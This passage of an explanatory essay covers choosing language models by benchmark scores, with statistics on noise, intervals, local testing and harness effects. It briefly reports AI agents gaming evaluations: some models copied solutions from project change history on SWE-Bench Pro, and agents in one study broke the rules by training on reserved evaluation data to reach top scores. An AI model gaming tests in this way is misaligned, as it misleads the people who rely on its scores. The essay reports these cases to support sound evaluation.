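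In principle, such a standard is a crude substitute for giving failures the right weight, but hospitals often can't agree on how much weight a serious error should get, and a regulator may set the standard for them. The standard also adds a third option, deploying neither model. Claxton's argument still applies with that option included, but the hospital then has to compare both models with its existing way of working, and a benchmark doesn't measure how good that is.

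Prior evidence is the condition most likely to affect an ordinary purchase. Suppose the buyer knows from past comparisons that models like A and B usually differ by only a point or two, and represents this with a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Combining it with the test result gives

expected gap = observed gap × 2² / ( 2² + 1.73² ) = 2.0 × 0.57 = 1.1 points

A still has an 81% probability of being the better system, but its expected advantage falls from $100,000 a year to about $57,000, which no longer covers the $60,000 cost of switching within the year. With the same 2-point gap on 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.35 points, the expected advantage would be $97,000 and switching would be worthwhile. Two buyers who follow Claxton's rule can therefore make opposite choices from the same scores if one test was more precise.

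When models have taken tests of different lengths, the same effect can change which one comes first. Dominitz and Manski cite a formula by the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann for predicting an average from a sample. It pulls a score p on n questions towards one half:

( p√n + ½ ) / ( √n + 1 )

The formula lowers A's 84% on 400 questions to 82.4%, and a newcomer's 86% on only 50 questions to 81.5%, which puts the newcomer below A. It minimises the largest regret when predicting a single score, but it isn't a rule for choosing between models. It also pulls scores towards one half, which is an odd target if most models score around 80%. A buyer who knows they do should pull towards 80% instead, which still makes a high score on a short test count for less.

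The source of the evidence matters too. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, defends significance tests for approving innovations when the proposers profit from approval, know more than the judge about the innovation's quality, and must pay for the trial. A strict test can then discourage people with poor products from paying for a trial in the hope of a lucky result. AI developers fit the first two conditions well, since they earn money from a high rank and choose which results to publish. They fit the third less well because running a benchmark is cheap compared with the sales it might bring, so even a strict test may not deter a developer who can keep trying in private.

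### What the calculation needs

People who want published intervals can reply that expected benefit depends on the uncertainty, because it is an average over the possible true accuracies. If benefit rises in a straight line with accuracy and the buyer has no prior evidence, that average depends only on the score, not the interval. But in many organisations costs don't change in a straight line with accuracy, so the interval can affect the choice.

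Suppose the organisation's support staff can handle up to 180,000 failures a year, and each failure beyond that costs $20 in overtime. A's expected failure rate is 16%, or 160,000 failures, so the score alone implies no overtime. But A's true failure rate could well be above 18%, the most the staff can handle. Averaging over a bell curve with A's standard error of 1.83 points gives an expected 1,280 failures beyond the limit and an overtime bill of about $25,600. To calculate this, a buyer needs the standard error as well as the 84% score.

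Health economists accept this point. *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (2015) describes how they calculate net benefit for each plausible set of values and average the results. The University of York's account of the influence of Claxton and colleagues, *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, records that NICE has required this kind of probabilistic analysis since 2008. Claxton was the lead author of a 2005 paper that describes such analysis in its title as "not an optional extra".

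The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Claxton rejects keeping the current option because an interval includes zero, but buyers still need a standard error to calculate the value of information, weigh prior evidence and estimate the chance of missing a safety standard. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) combines the two approaches for language models. Before recommending more measurement, it checks whether the remaining uncertainty could change which model gets which work. If a leaderboard publishes only the scores 84% and 82%, a buyer can pick A when nothing else is at stake, but can't tell whether A is worth $60,000 to install.

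## The case for testing in the place of use

The expected-benefit calculation valued A's 2-point lead at $100,000 a year on the assumption that A would also lead by 2 points on the organisation's own requests. No analysis of the 400 benchmark questions can confirm that assumption, and published intervals don't include the uncertainty from a mismatch between the test and the work. Supporters of local testing, which means running the candidate systems on a sample of the buyer's own work, think this mismatch is often the largest source of uncertainty in the choice.

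### How practitioners use benchmark scores

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews from September 2024 with 19 people in the United States, of whom eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A low score could rule out a model, but a high score wasn't enough to get it deployed. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or cancel a launch, because of a benchmark.

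Researchers mostly needed to know whether a new method beat the old one, which a benchmark could show, but product and policy staff needed to know whether a model was good enough for the people who would rely on it. A PhD student who worked on medical models said that scores on multiple-choice questions didn't reflect how the models performed in clinics. Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which was as accurate as experts' labels had suggested.

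Benchmarks worked much better for speech recognition, where the usual score is the share of words a system gets wrong. That is close to what users care about, so someone buying transcription software needs a local test less than a hospital that wants summaries of patient notes does.

The sample was small, and Hardy and colleagues found some participants through others' recommendations, so the interviews show how some practitioners reason but not how common each view is. The findings are compatible with the survey of chief information officers that Ganhotra cites, because people can routinely consult a score without letting it settle the choice. A local test may also prove inadequate, since product and policy staff in the interviews often found even their own organisations' benchmarks inadequate for big decisions.

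### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, filtered them using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review those that remained.

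Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 39% took at least some of their items from whatever data was easy to get. Of the papers, 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

That last figure supports the case for intervals, but missing intervals are also the easiest of these faults to fix. A few lines of code can add an interval to an existing benchmark, while unrepresentative tasks have to be replaced. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. The score could mislead a company that wants a model to check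 invoices, even if the interval were very narrow.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier and describe research benchmarks, so the figures may not hold for newer commercial leaderboards.

### A narrow interval around a wrong score

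SWE-Bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench Verified, has 731 public coding tasks. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 77.4% to 83.2% for the 80.3% score, which looks precise enough for most purposes.

OpenAI recommended the benchmark on 23 February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, after an audit. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, its tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They counted 249, or 34.1%. Neither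 review covered the tasks the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

Some of the faults made correct work fail. As in SWE-bench Verified, tests required details that the task description never mentioned, and some descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests were too weak to catch incomplete fixes.

A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes must have come from broken ones. A model can pass a broken task because the test is weak, or by guessing the hidden requirement or finding the answer. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

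The model's pass rate on the 482 sound tasks could be anywhere from 70%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is five times as wide as the interval. As with any bias, more tasks of the same quality wouldn't narrow this range.

Faulty items can also reverse a close ranking. In the running example, A alone was right on 28 questions and B alone on 20. If nine of A's 28 were faulty, removing them would put B ahead by one. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks. With that second score, a buyer could see whether A still leads.

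### What an overall rank leaves out

A sound benchmark can still combine results that a buyer needs to see separately. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index merges nine evaluations into one number. One of them, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong guesses among the questions it fails to answer correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means the model guesses wrongly on half of those questions, not half of all questions.

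Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports these rates for leading models in late October. The last three columns convert them into results per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Overall index | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 11% | 580 | 46 | 374 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 50% | 653 | 174 | 173 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% | 480 | 21 | 499 |

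The breakdown for Opus 5.5 is inferred from its AA-Omniscience score of 48, assuming the score equals the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. That formula fits both Gemini models.

Carbon and Opus 5.5 are one point apart overall, but Opus 5.5 gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. It gives 73 more right answers than Carbon and 128 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon is nine points behind Carbon overall, but it becomes the best of the three once a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a right answer does good, which could easily be true for questions about drug doses.

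The overall index can't reflect this because Artificial Analysis (2026) gives avoiding hallucinations only 5% of the weight. Cutting a model's hallucination rate from 50% to 4% would add about 2.3 points to its index. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place overall with a hallucination rate of 59% (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). It scored 5 points higher than its predecessor overall but no higher on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents. An engineering department that upgraded because of the overall rank might have seen no benefit.

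Rank also doesn't reflect price or speed. The top model in November, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, cost $26.54 per index task and took 44 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The third-placed model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 61, cost $6.44 and took about 21 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

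A buyer can look up all these figures separately, and for some purchases that will be enough. But AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without documents or a search tool, whereas a hospital's summariser works from the patient's notes. To find out whether the summariser invents allergies that aren't in the notes, the hospital would need to test it on notes.

### Defining the target before measuring

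A local test can repeat the same mistakes if nobody decides what it should measure. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, and international guidelines for clinical trials describe how to define one. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts those guidelines to AI. The evaluator first states the purpose of the test and which systems it covers, then defines the four parts of the estimand, and only then chooses how to estimate it and measure the uncertainty.

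For the hospital, the four parts might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Population and conditions | All patient summaries needed next year, in the usual mix of wards, with the hospital's own prompts and record software |
| Data handling | Three doctors grade each summary and the majority decides; a request that times out counts as a failure |
| Outcome | Whether a doctor could sign the summary without correcting a fact |
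| Aggregation | The share of summaries that pass, with dangerous errors counted separately |

Binette and Reiter show that a test can favor the worse system when it doesn't match the estimand. In one example, two programs sort 400 photographs of 40 people by identity. On the full set, the better program scores 0.87 and the worse one 0.73. An evaluator who tests them on ten randomly chosen people will pick the worse program 66% of the time. Ten people give far fewer pairs of strangers to confuse, so the worse program's main weakness has less effect and its average score rises to 0.90.

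Their second example compares two ways of predicting house values in California. A standard check on 2,000 districts picked the worse method about 75% of the time. That method predicted absurd values, some of them minus several million dollars, for a few unusual districts that the sample didn't contain. A hospital's test could miss a rare kind of patient in the same way.

With language models, the mix of requests can decide the order. Binette and Reiter compared two small, older models on a test of following formatting instructions:

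| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 45% |

Llama does better overall if more than 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral does better otherwise. A buyer can't tell which model to choose without looking at its own requests. If 70% of them are easy, Llama would score 72.4% and Mistral 69.5%.

### How to run a local comparison

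Suppose the hospital has written down its estimand and wants to compare A with B. It begins by drawing 100 requests at random from recent months, because staff who pick examples from memory tend to choose strange or difficult ones. If some patients have many notes, the hospital should sample patients instead of notes, so that the requests are independent. An engineering department can use reports of bugs its staff have already fixed, provided it hides the fixes and the later history of the code from the models.

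Both models then run in the software that staff will use, with the same documents, tools and time limits. If each works best with its own harness, a fair test compares the two complete systems. Whoever adjusts the prompts should spend equal effort on each system and practise on requests outside the sample. Otherwise the test partly measures how well someone tuned a prompt to those 100 requests.

Doctors can grade 100 pairs of summaries themselves, without knowing which model wrote which. For larger tests, the hospital may want a language model to do the grading, but it then has to check that model's grades against human ones. A nurse interviewed by Hardy and colleagues recommended having people validate how closely a metric matches what its users really want. A grader that is right 95% of the time can still favour one model's style, so high overall agreement isn't enough. Doctors should check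 every request where only one system passed, because those requests decide the comparison. They should also check a random sample of the others to find differences between the systems that the grader missed.

Every request goes to both systems, which allows a paired comparison. Suppose that out of 100 requests, A alone passes 4 and B alone passes 8. B then leads by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +10.7.

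The hospital should also report results for each type of request. It can sample more heavily from a small ward and then weight each ward's result by its share of the real work, as in the calculation for easy and hard questions. These subgroup results will be rough, because twenty requests from one ward would include only two or three on which A and B differ. A sample that small can reveal a glaring failure but not a modest one.

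The tester should measure the cost per request and include it in the same report. Token prices (what a provider charges for each fragment of text) can mislead, because models write different amounts. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon's token prices were 25% lower than Gemini 4 Carbon's, but its cost per task was only about 17% lower because it wrote about 15% more. For the hospital, the time doctors spend correcting summaries may well cost more than either model.

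### Whether small local tests are worth running

One hundred requests are too few to detect a 2-point gap reliably. The usual formula gives a sample size of about 2,350, and small samples also need special intervals. The benchmark's interval is narrower, but it only covers the gap on benchmark questions. To compare the two tests fairly, the buyer has to account for the chance that the gap is different at work.

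Let τ be the typical difference between A's lead on the benchmark and its lead on the buyer's requests. The benchmark's total error as a guide to the buyer's work is then

√( SE² + τ² )

where SE is the paired standard error of 1.73 points. A local test of n requests has no τ if the requests are representative. If A and B disagree about as often on them as on the benchmark, its standard error is √(0.1196/n). Setting the two errors equal gives the number of local requests that are as informative as the benchmark:

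| τ | Total error, 400 benchmark questions | Local requests that match 400 benchmark questions | Local requests that match an unlimited benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.0 points | 300 | 1,196 |
| 2 points | 2.6 points | 171 | 299 |
| 5 points | 5.3 points | 43 | 48 |

If τ is 5 points, 48 real requests are as informative as a benchmark of any size. Bean and colleagues similarly say that a small, well-sampled test can have higher construct validity than a large one. But if the benchmark closely resembles the work and τ is only 1 point, the 400 published questions are more informative than 100 local requests, and they cost the buyer nothing.

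Buyers rarely know τ. The formatting test suggests that it can be large, since the gap between the two models changed by 17 points from easy questions to hard ones. The formula also treats the mismatch as equally likely to favour either model, but a benchmark can consistently favour one.

A buyer can also combine the two tests by weighting each result by one over its squared error. With τ at 5 points, A's 2-point lead on the benchmark gets much less weight than B's 4-point lead on the hospital's 100 requests. In the combined estimate, B leads by about 2.2 points and has a 78% probability of being better. By the rule of expected benefit, the hospital should choose B if the two systems cost the same, although neither test alone shows a statistically significant gap.

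Small tests are much less useful for measuring rare, dangerous errors. If a system makes no such errors in 100 requests, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 in every 10,000 summaries. This is another reason to start with a supervised deployment, and the hospital can use the doctors' checks to extend the test. If it sends 100 requests a week to both systems and has doctors grade the results, the margin of error on the gap between the systems will shrink from 6.7 points to 1.8 after three months, as long as neither provider changes its model.

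## Are the gaps between leading models larger than the noise?

People who trust rankings and people who want uncertainty intervals disagree first about how large the gaps on real leaderboards are relative to the noise. If the prompt, harness and grader stay fixed, the noise comes mainly from the choice of tasks and from variation between runs.

### Running the same test again

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For instance, Qwen3-32B solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks, depending on the run, in the same harness with the same settings.

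A range tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of spread. Across the twelve combinations, it was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve are typically about three standard deviations apart, so the ranges are about as wide as we would expect from these standard deviations.

Small differences early in a run can determine whether it succeeds. In two runs at temperature zero on a task from Django, a web framework, Qwen3-32B produced identical text for the first 93 tokens (fragments of words). In one run, the model then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

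The number of runs each system needs for a comparison follows from the run-to-run standard deviation σ and the gap δ:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

At the median σ of 1.5 points, a tester needs 9 runs of each system to detect a 2-point gap with 80% power, and 36 to detect a 1-point gap. For two systems on 500 tasks, 36 runs each comes to 36,000 attempts.

Those numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. If two agents each solve about 64% of the tasks, the gap between their scores has a total standard error of about 2.2 points by Wang's rule of thumb. If each agent's score also has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points, as the strongest agent's did in one set-up, then run noise contributes 1.6 points of that error and the choice of tasks about 1.5 (the total is the square root of the sum of their squares). Even with unlimited runs, the margin of error for the wider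 population of tasks would be about ±2.9 points, too wide to establish a 2-point gap.

The choice of tasks matters much less when the two systems are closely related. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, task noise was about a sixth of run noise.

Models A and B are somewhere in between if, as assumed earlier, the choice of questions contributes half as much noise as the variation in answers. Five runs of each model would then reliably detect a true 2-point gap on the 400 questions themselves. But no number of runs on those questions would give 80% power to detect a 2-point gap across the wider population of questions.

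### Neighbouring and distant ranks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, with at least five attempts at each. In 2026 its public results included 26 agents, which make 325 pairs. If an analyst resamples whole tasks and corrects for the number of comparisons, about 77% of all pairs differ significantly. Only one of the 25 pairs ranked next to each other does, compared with about 83% of the remaining pairs. Quoting only the result for neighbouring pairs can make the leaderboard look useless, while the figure for all pairs alone can make it look more decisive than it is.

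Failing to find a difference between the models in the other 23% of pairs doesn't show that they are statistically equivalent. To show equivalence, a buyer chooses the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then checks that a 90% interval for the true gap lies entirely within that limit. (The level is 90% because each end of the interval is a separate test at 5%.) For A and B, the interval runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points. The 400 questions show only that the models are within about 5 points of each other, which few buyers would call equivalent.

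Treating repeated attempts as independent would make Terminal-Bench 2.0 look about twice as precise as it is. The correlation between two attempts by one agent at the same task was roughly 0.5 to 0.8. At 0.65, the middle of that range, five attempts per task give a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.65, or 3.6. The correct confidence interval is then √3.6, or about 1.9, times as wide as one that treats every attempt as a new task. Because agents did much the same on a task each time, extra attempts would add little precision, and the leaderboard needs more tasks instead.

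Two other 2026 benchmarks show how much the answer varies. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 coding agents on speeding up scientific programs and scored them by the share of running time saved. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on bookkeeping tasks and scored the share of requirements each response met.

| Benchmark | Systems | Tasks | Runs per task | Pairs that differ significantly | Neighbouring pairs that do |
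|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 26 | 89 | 5 or more | about 250 of 325 | 1 of 25 |
| Accelerate Bench 1.1 | 16 | 32 | 1 | 64 of 120 | 1 or 2 of 15 |
| APEX-Accounting | 9 | 160 | 3 | 34 of 36 | 6 of 8 |

Much of the difference comes from how close the systems' scores are. Neighbouring systems are an average of 4 points apart on APEX-Accounting and 2.8 points apart on Accelerate Bench, which has a fifth as many tasks. Between ranks 5 and 13 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the average gap was only about 0.6 points. Adding systems to a leaderboard usually makes neighbours harder to separate, even if the test is just as good.

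The accounting result is the best evidence that gaps between leading models can be real, but its intervals are probably a little too narrow. The 160 tasks come from ten simulated companies, 16 from each, and Benchek and colleagues treated the tasks as independent. A correlation of just 0.05 between tasks from the same company would make the intervals about a third wider, which might be enough to make some neighbouring models hard to tell apart. *DataTrace* (2026), a test of how well agents trace the causes of data faults, avoids this problem by resampling whole environments. Its top and bottom models were clearly separated, but the intervals of neighbouring models in the middle overlapped.

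On Accelerate Bench, even a large lead was barely significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4%, and the interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0.0 to 17.3. Much of the gap comes from three tasks on which the provider's safety system stopped Opus. Liu and colleagues counted these as failures. If Opus had matched Sonnet's results on those tasks, it would have scored 65.2%.

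Liu and colleagues' intervals reflect the luck of individual runs as well as the variation between tasks, because each agent ran each task once and the researchers resampled those results. Their warning that the intervals cover only the variation between tasks is therefore too cautious.

More test items don't guarantee a clear winner if the leaders are very close. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers systems that work out which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Even with 4,861 test items, the top systems were too close to rank.

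Some of the large gaps on Terminal-Bench 2.0 reflect the harness more than the model. Claude Haiku 4.5's score varied by 22 points across two harnesses, Claude Opus 4.5's by 15 across four, Claude Opus 4.6's by 8 across two, and Qwen3-Coder-480B's by 6 across three. Gemini 3 Pro's score varied by only 4 points across four harnesses, which could easily be chance, since the highest and lowest of four noisy scores usually differ by a few points. The 22- and 15-point differences are much too large to be chance, and far larger than the gaps between neighbouring scores near the top.

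### Whether the order holds when the runs are repeated

Rankings are more stable when the same agents repeat the same tasks. Liu and colleagues ran eight agents three times on all 32 tasks in an earlier version of Accelerate Bench. An agent's result on a single task varied by about 7 to 13 points on average, while its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points. Between any two rounds, only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents swapped places (Kendall's τ was 0.79 to 0.86).

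The first, second and last places never changed over the three rounds, and the leader's average was 6 points above the runner-up's. The third- and fourth-placed agents, which averaged 26.2% and 25.6%, swapped places once. The other swaps were among three agents that averaged 20.7%, 20.3% and 17.8%.

*Business Arena* (2026) is a harder test of stability because models run a simulated business in which early decisions affect the money and stock available later. Fifteen models ran the business ten times each. When each model's runs were repeatedly split into two random halves, the rankings from the two halves had an average Spearman correlation of 0.90, and the same three models led both rankings in 98.7% of splits.

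This supports choosing by rank, with two limits. First, Business Arena's ranking isn't an accident of particular runs, but it might change in another market because every run started from the same simulated world. Second, the rankings averaged five runs, while many leaderboard scores come from one. In the newer version of Accelerate Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored 47.2% and Hy4-Preview 45.2% on their first runs. Over three runs, their scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points, so a second run could easily have reversed their order. Part of that variation came from measurement, since timing and checking the same finished programs again moved a score by about 1.5 points.

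### When most of the variation is between runs

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) configured a scientific agent in 432 ways, varying its model, time limit, instructions and other settings, and ran each configuration five times on each of four tasks. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, and 46% from differences between configurations.

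The 54% figure describes single runs of single tasks. Averaging five runs divides the run-to-run variance by five, which would reduce its share of the total to about 19%. A benchmark score also averages over many tasks, so it would vary even less. The result is a strong reason not to judge an agent by one attempt at one task, but it doesn't mean that 54% of the differences on a leaderboard are noise.

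Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, put the share due to run noise at only 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 professional tasks. The two figures are compatible because they are shares of different totals. Sediqin and colleagues compared run noise with the differences between easy and hard tasks, which are very large, while Wiedmann and colleagues compared it with the differences between configurations. Even the smaller share is enough to affect a ranking, since it corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 points on one task and about 2.1 points on the average of all 87.

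An agent's average score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. When Sediqin and colleagues ran a set of tasks five times, 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model, moved between pass, partial credit and fail. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has no partial credit, 27% to 42% of tasks switched between pass and fail. Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of the 87 professional tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. For an organisation that needs an agent for a few fixed jobs, consistency on those jobs matters more than a small difference in rank.

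Such an organisation can't average out chance variation over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied that situation with a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They combined three coding agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. They scored each run by the program's AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

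The averages of the six agent-model pairings were within 0.0095 of each other, which is less than the typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107). If a team compared two agents on the same model with three runs of each, the weaker pairing would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the widest gap between agents on a single model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent, depending on the model.

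They also tried a larger model from the same family as one of the first two. It scored 0.0091 higher than the smaller model on average, a lead of 7.1 standard errors, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But the gap is smaller than the typical difference between one run and the next, so the smaller model would still win 28% of comparisons based on one run of each.

A team that needs a good result more than a ranking may get better value from repeated attempts than from a larger model. Making three attempts and keeping the best one that followed the rules raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the larger model did. Checking for rule violations was essential because the seven highest scores in the main experiment all came from runs that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs did so, half of them by training on data reserved for evaluation.

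Noise is also high for methods that automatically redesign an agent's harness. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports that detecting a 1.2-point gap between two such methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1 takes 181 runs of each. A 3.4-point gap, the median lead reported in nine papers on these methods, takes 23 runs of each, and a 6.6-point gap takes 6. On SpreadsheetBench, the same three gaps need only 33, 5 and 2 runs, so a run count that is adequate on one benchmark can be far too low on another.

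### Leads that depend on a few votes

A ranking based on votes can also depend on very few of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the top model on Chatbot Arena (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025). The data were old, and the models ranked first before and after the removal were both preview versions of GPT-4.

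Testing every possible pair of votes would mean recalculating the scores about 1.65 billion times. Huang and colleagues instead estimate how the gap between two models would change without each vote:

change in gap ≈ −h × (y − p)

Here y is 1 if the first model in the match won and 0 if it lost, p is its chance of winning according to the Bradley–Terry scores, and h measures how strongly a match between those two models affects the gap. The method removes the votes that do most to keep the current order, then recalculates all the scores exactly. Any reversal it reports is therefore real, but it can miss some.

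Surprising results have the most influence. If a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, y − p is −0.95, compared with −0.5 for a loss to an equally strong model. The two deleted votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing them moved it from second place to first.

This fragility is different from sampling error. A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary if a different random sample of people had voted, whereas Huang and colleagues look for the votes whose removal would do the most damage. Suppose A and B answered a million questions and disagreed as often as before, but A led by only 0.2 points. The lead would be almost six standard errors, so chance would be a very poor explanation. Yet deleting just over 0.2% of the questions, chosen to hurt A, could reverse it. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error, but the share of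 the data that must be removed to reverse the lead depends mainly on the lead's size.

Random deletions affect the top ranking much less. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In each of their other datasets, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials.

The 23 reversals suggest that the leaders were practically tied. Removing a random 1% of votes typically shifts a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so the order could change that often only if the lead was even smaller than that. An ordinary confidence interval would also have shown this. When Huang and colleagues used Arena's interval-based ranks, in which several models can share first place, they had to remove 29 votes instead of two to change the set of leaders.

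The other datasets also suggest that close competition explains much of the fragility. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a ranking of NBA results. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much less fragile, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions explain the difference, but MT-bench also compared only six models. The method is useful for finding odd votes that someone should read, but it is a poor way to decide whether a lead is real.

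### How tasks and runs determine which gaps are visible

With the mix of noise assumed for A and B, the smallest gap that a test can detect with 80% power is:

| Questions | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7 points | 5.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 400 | 4.8 points | 2.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,600 | 2.4 points | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |

Going from one run to five reduces the noise about as much as nearly tripling the number of questions. This comparison will differ on other tests, and extra runs help less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents' results vary less from run to run.

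For 89 tasks with five runs each, the same calculation gives about 6 points. Adjacent systems on leaderboards of that size are often less than 3 points apart, so their order is mostly uncertain. Systems 10 or more points apart almost always differ on that kind of task. Gaps of 3 to 6 points can be real, as the accounting benchmark shows, but a buyer needs to know how many tasks and runs were used to judge them.

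## Does a ranking hold when the task, prompt or harness changes?

Running the same test again can show how much of a lead is luck, but not whether the lead would survive in a different harness. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes two models that swap places when the harness changes:

| Harness | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | 73.9% (±2.5) | 66.1% (±2.7) | +7.8 |
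| The developer's own (Gemini CLI or Claude Code) | 65.8% (±2.7) | 68.9% (±2.8) | −3.1 |

The margins in the second row overlap, so Opus 4.7 may not really be better there. But Gemini's lead changed by 10.9 points between the rows, which would still be barely significant if each margin were only one standard error. The next Gemini model, 3.1 Pro, scored almost the same in both harnesses (65.6% and 65.8%), so a buyer couldn't have predicted the harness's effect on one version from its effect on the other.

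Hardt's argument for ranks depends on changes affecting all models about equally. If a harness helps some models more than others, this interaction can reorder them. A ranking is more likely to hold in new conditions when such interactions are small compared with the lasting differences between models.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

Generalizability theory is a way to estimate both. Lee Cronbach and other psychologists set it out in a 1972 book. Testing specialists use it to work out, for instance, how much of the variation in essay marks comes from the pupils and how much from the questions and the markers.

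*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied it to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that tests agents on work such as web browsing, scientific programming and customer service. The data cover 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses. A model run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.

They treat the log-odds of success on each attempt as a sum of separate effects, then estimate how much each effect varies. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the reliability is

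V_M / ( V_M + V_MT/n_T + V_MH/n_H + V_e/(n_T × n_H) )

V_M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. V_MT is the extra variance that arises because some models suit particular tasks, and V_MH is the same for particular harnesses. V_e is the remaining variance, including run-to-run variation. n_T and n_H are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. Task difficulty and general harness quality don't appear because they affect every model equally. A reliability of 0 means the ranking is all noise, and 1 means it has no error.

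A buyer who will deploy one of the tested combinations needs a ranking of systems instead. A good match between a model and its harness is then a real advantage, so V_MH moves to the top of the fraction, together with the variance between harnesses, V_H:

(V_M + V_H + V_MH) / ( V_M + V_H + V_MH + (V_MT + V_HT + V_e)/n_T )

V_HT is the variance because some harnesses suit particular tasks. Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for systems but only 0.148 to 0.841 for models. These are the results for six of them:

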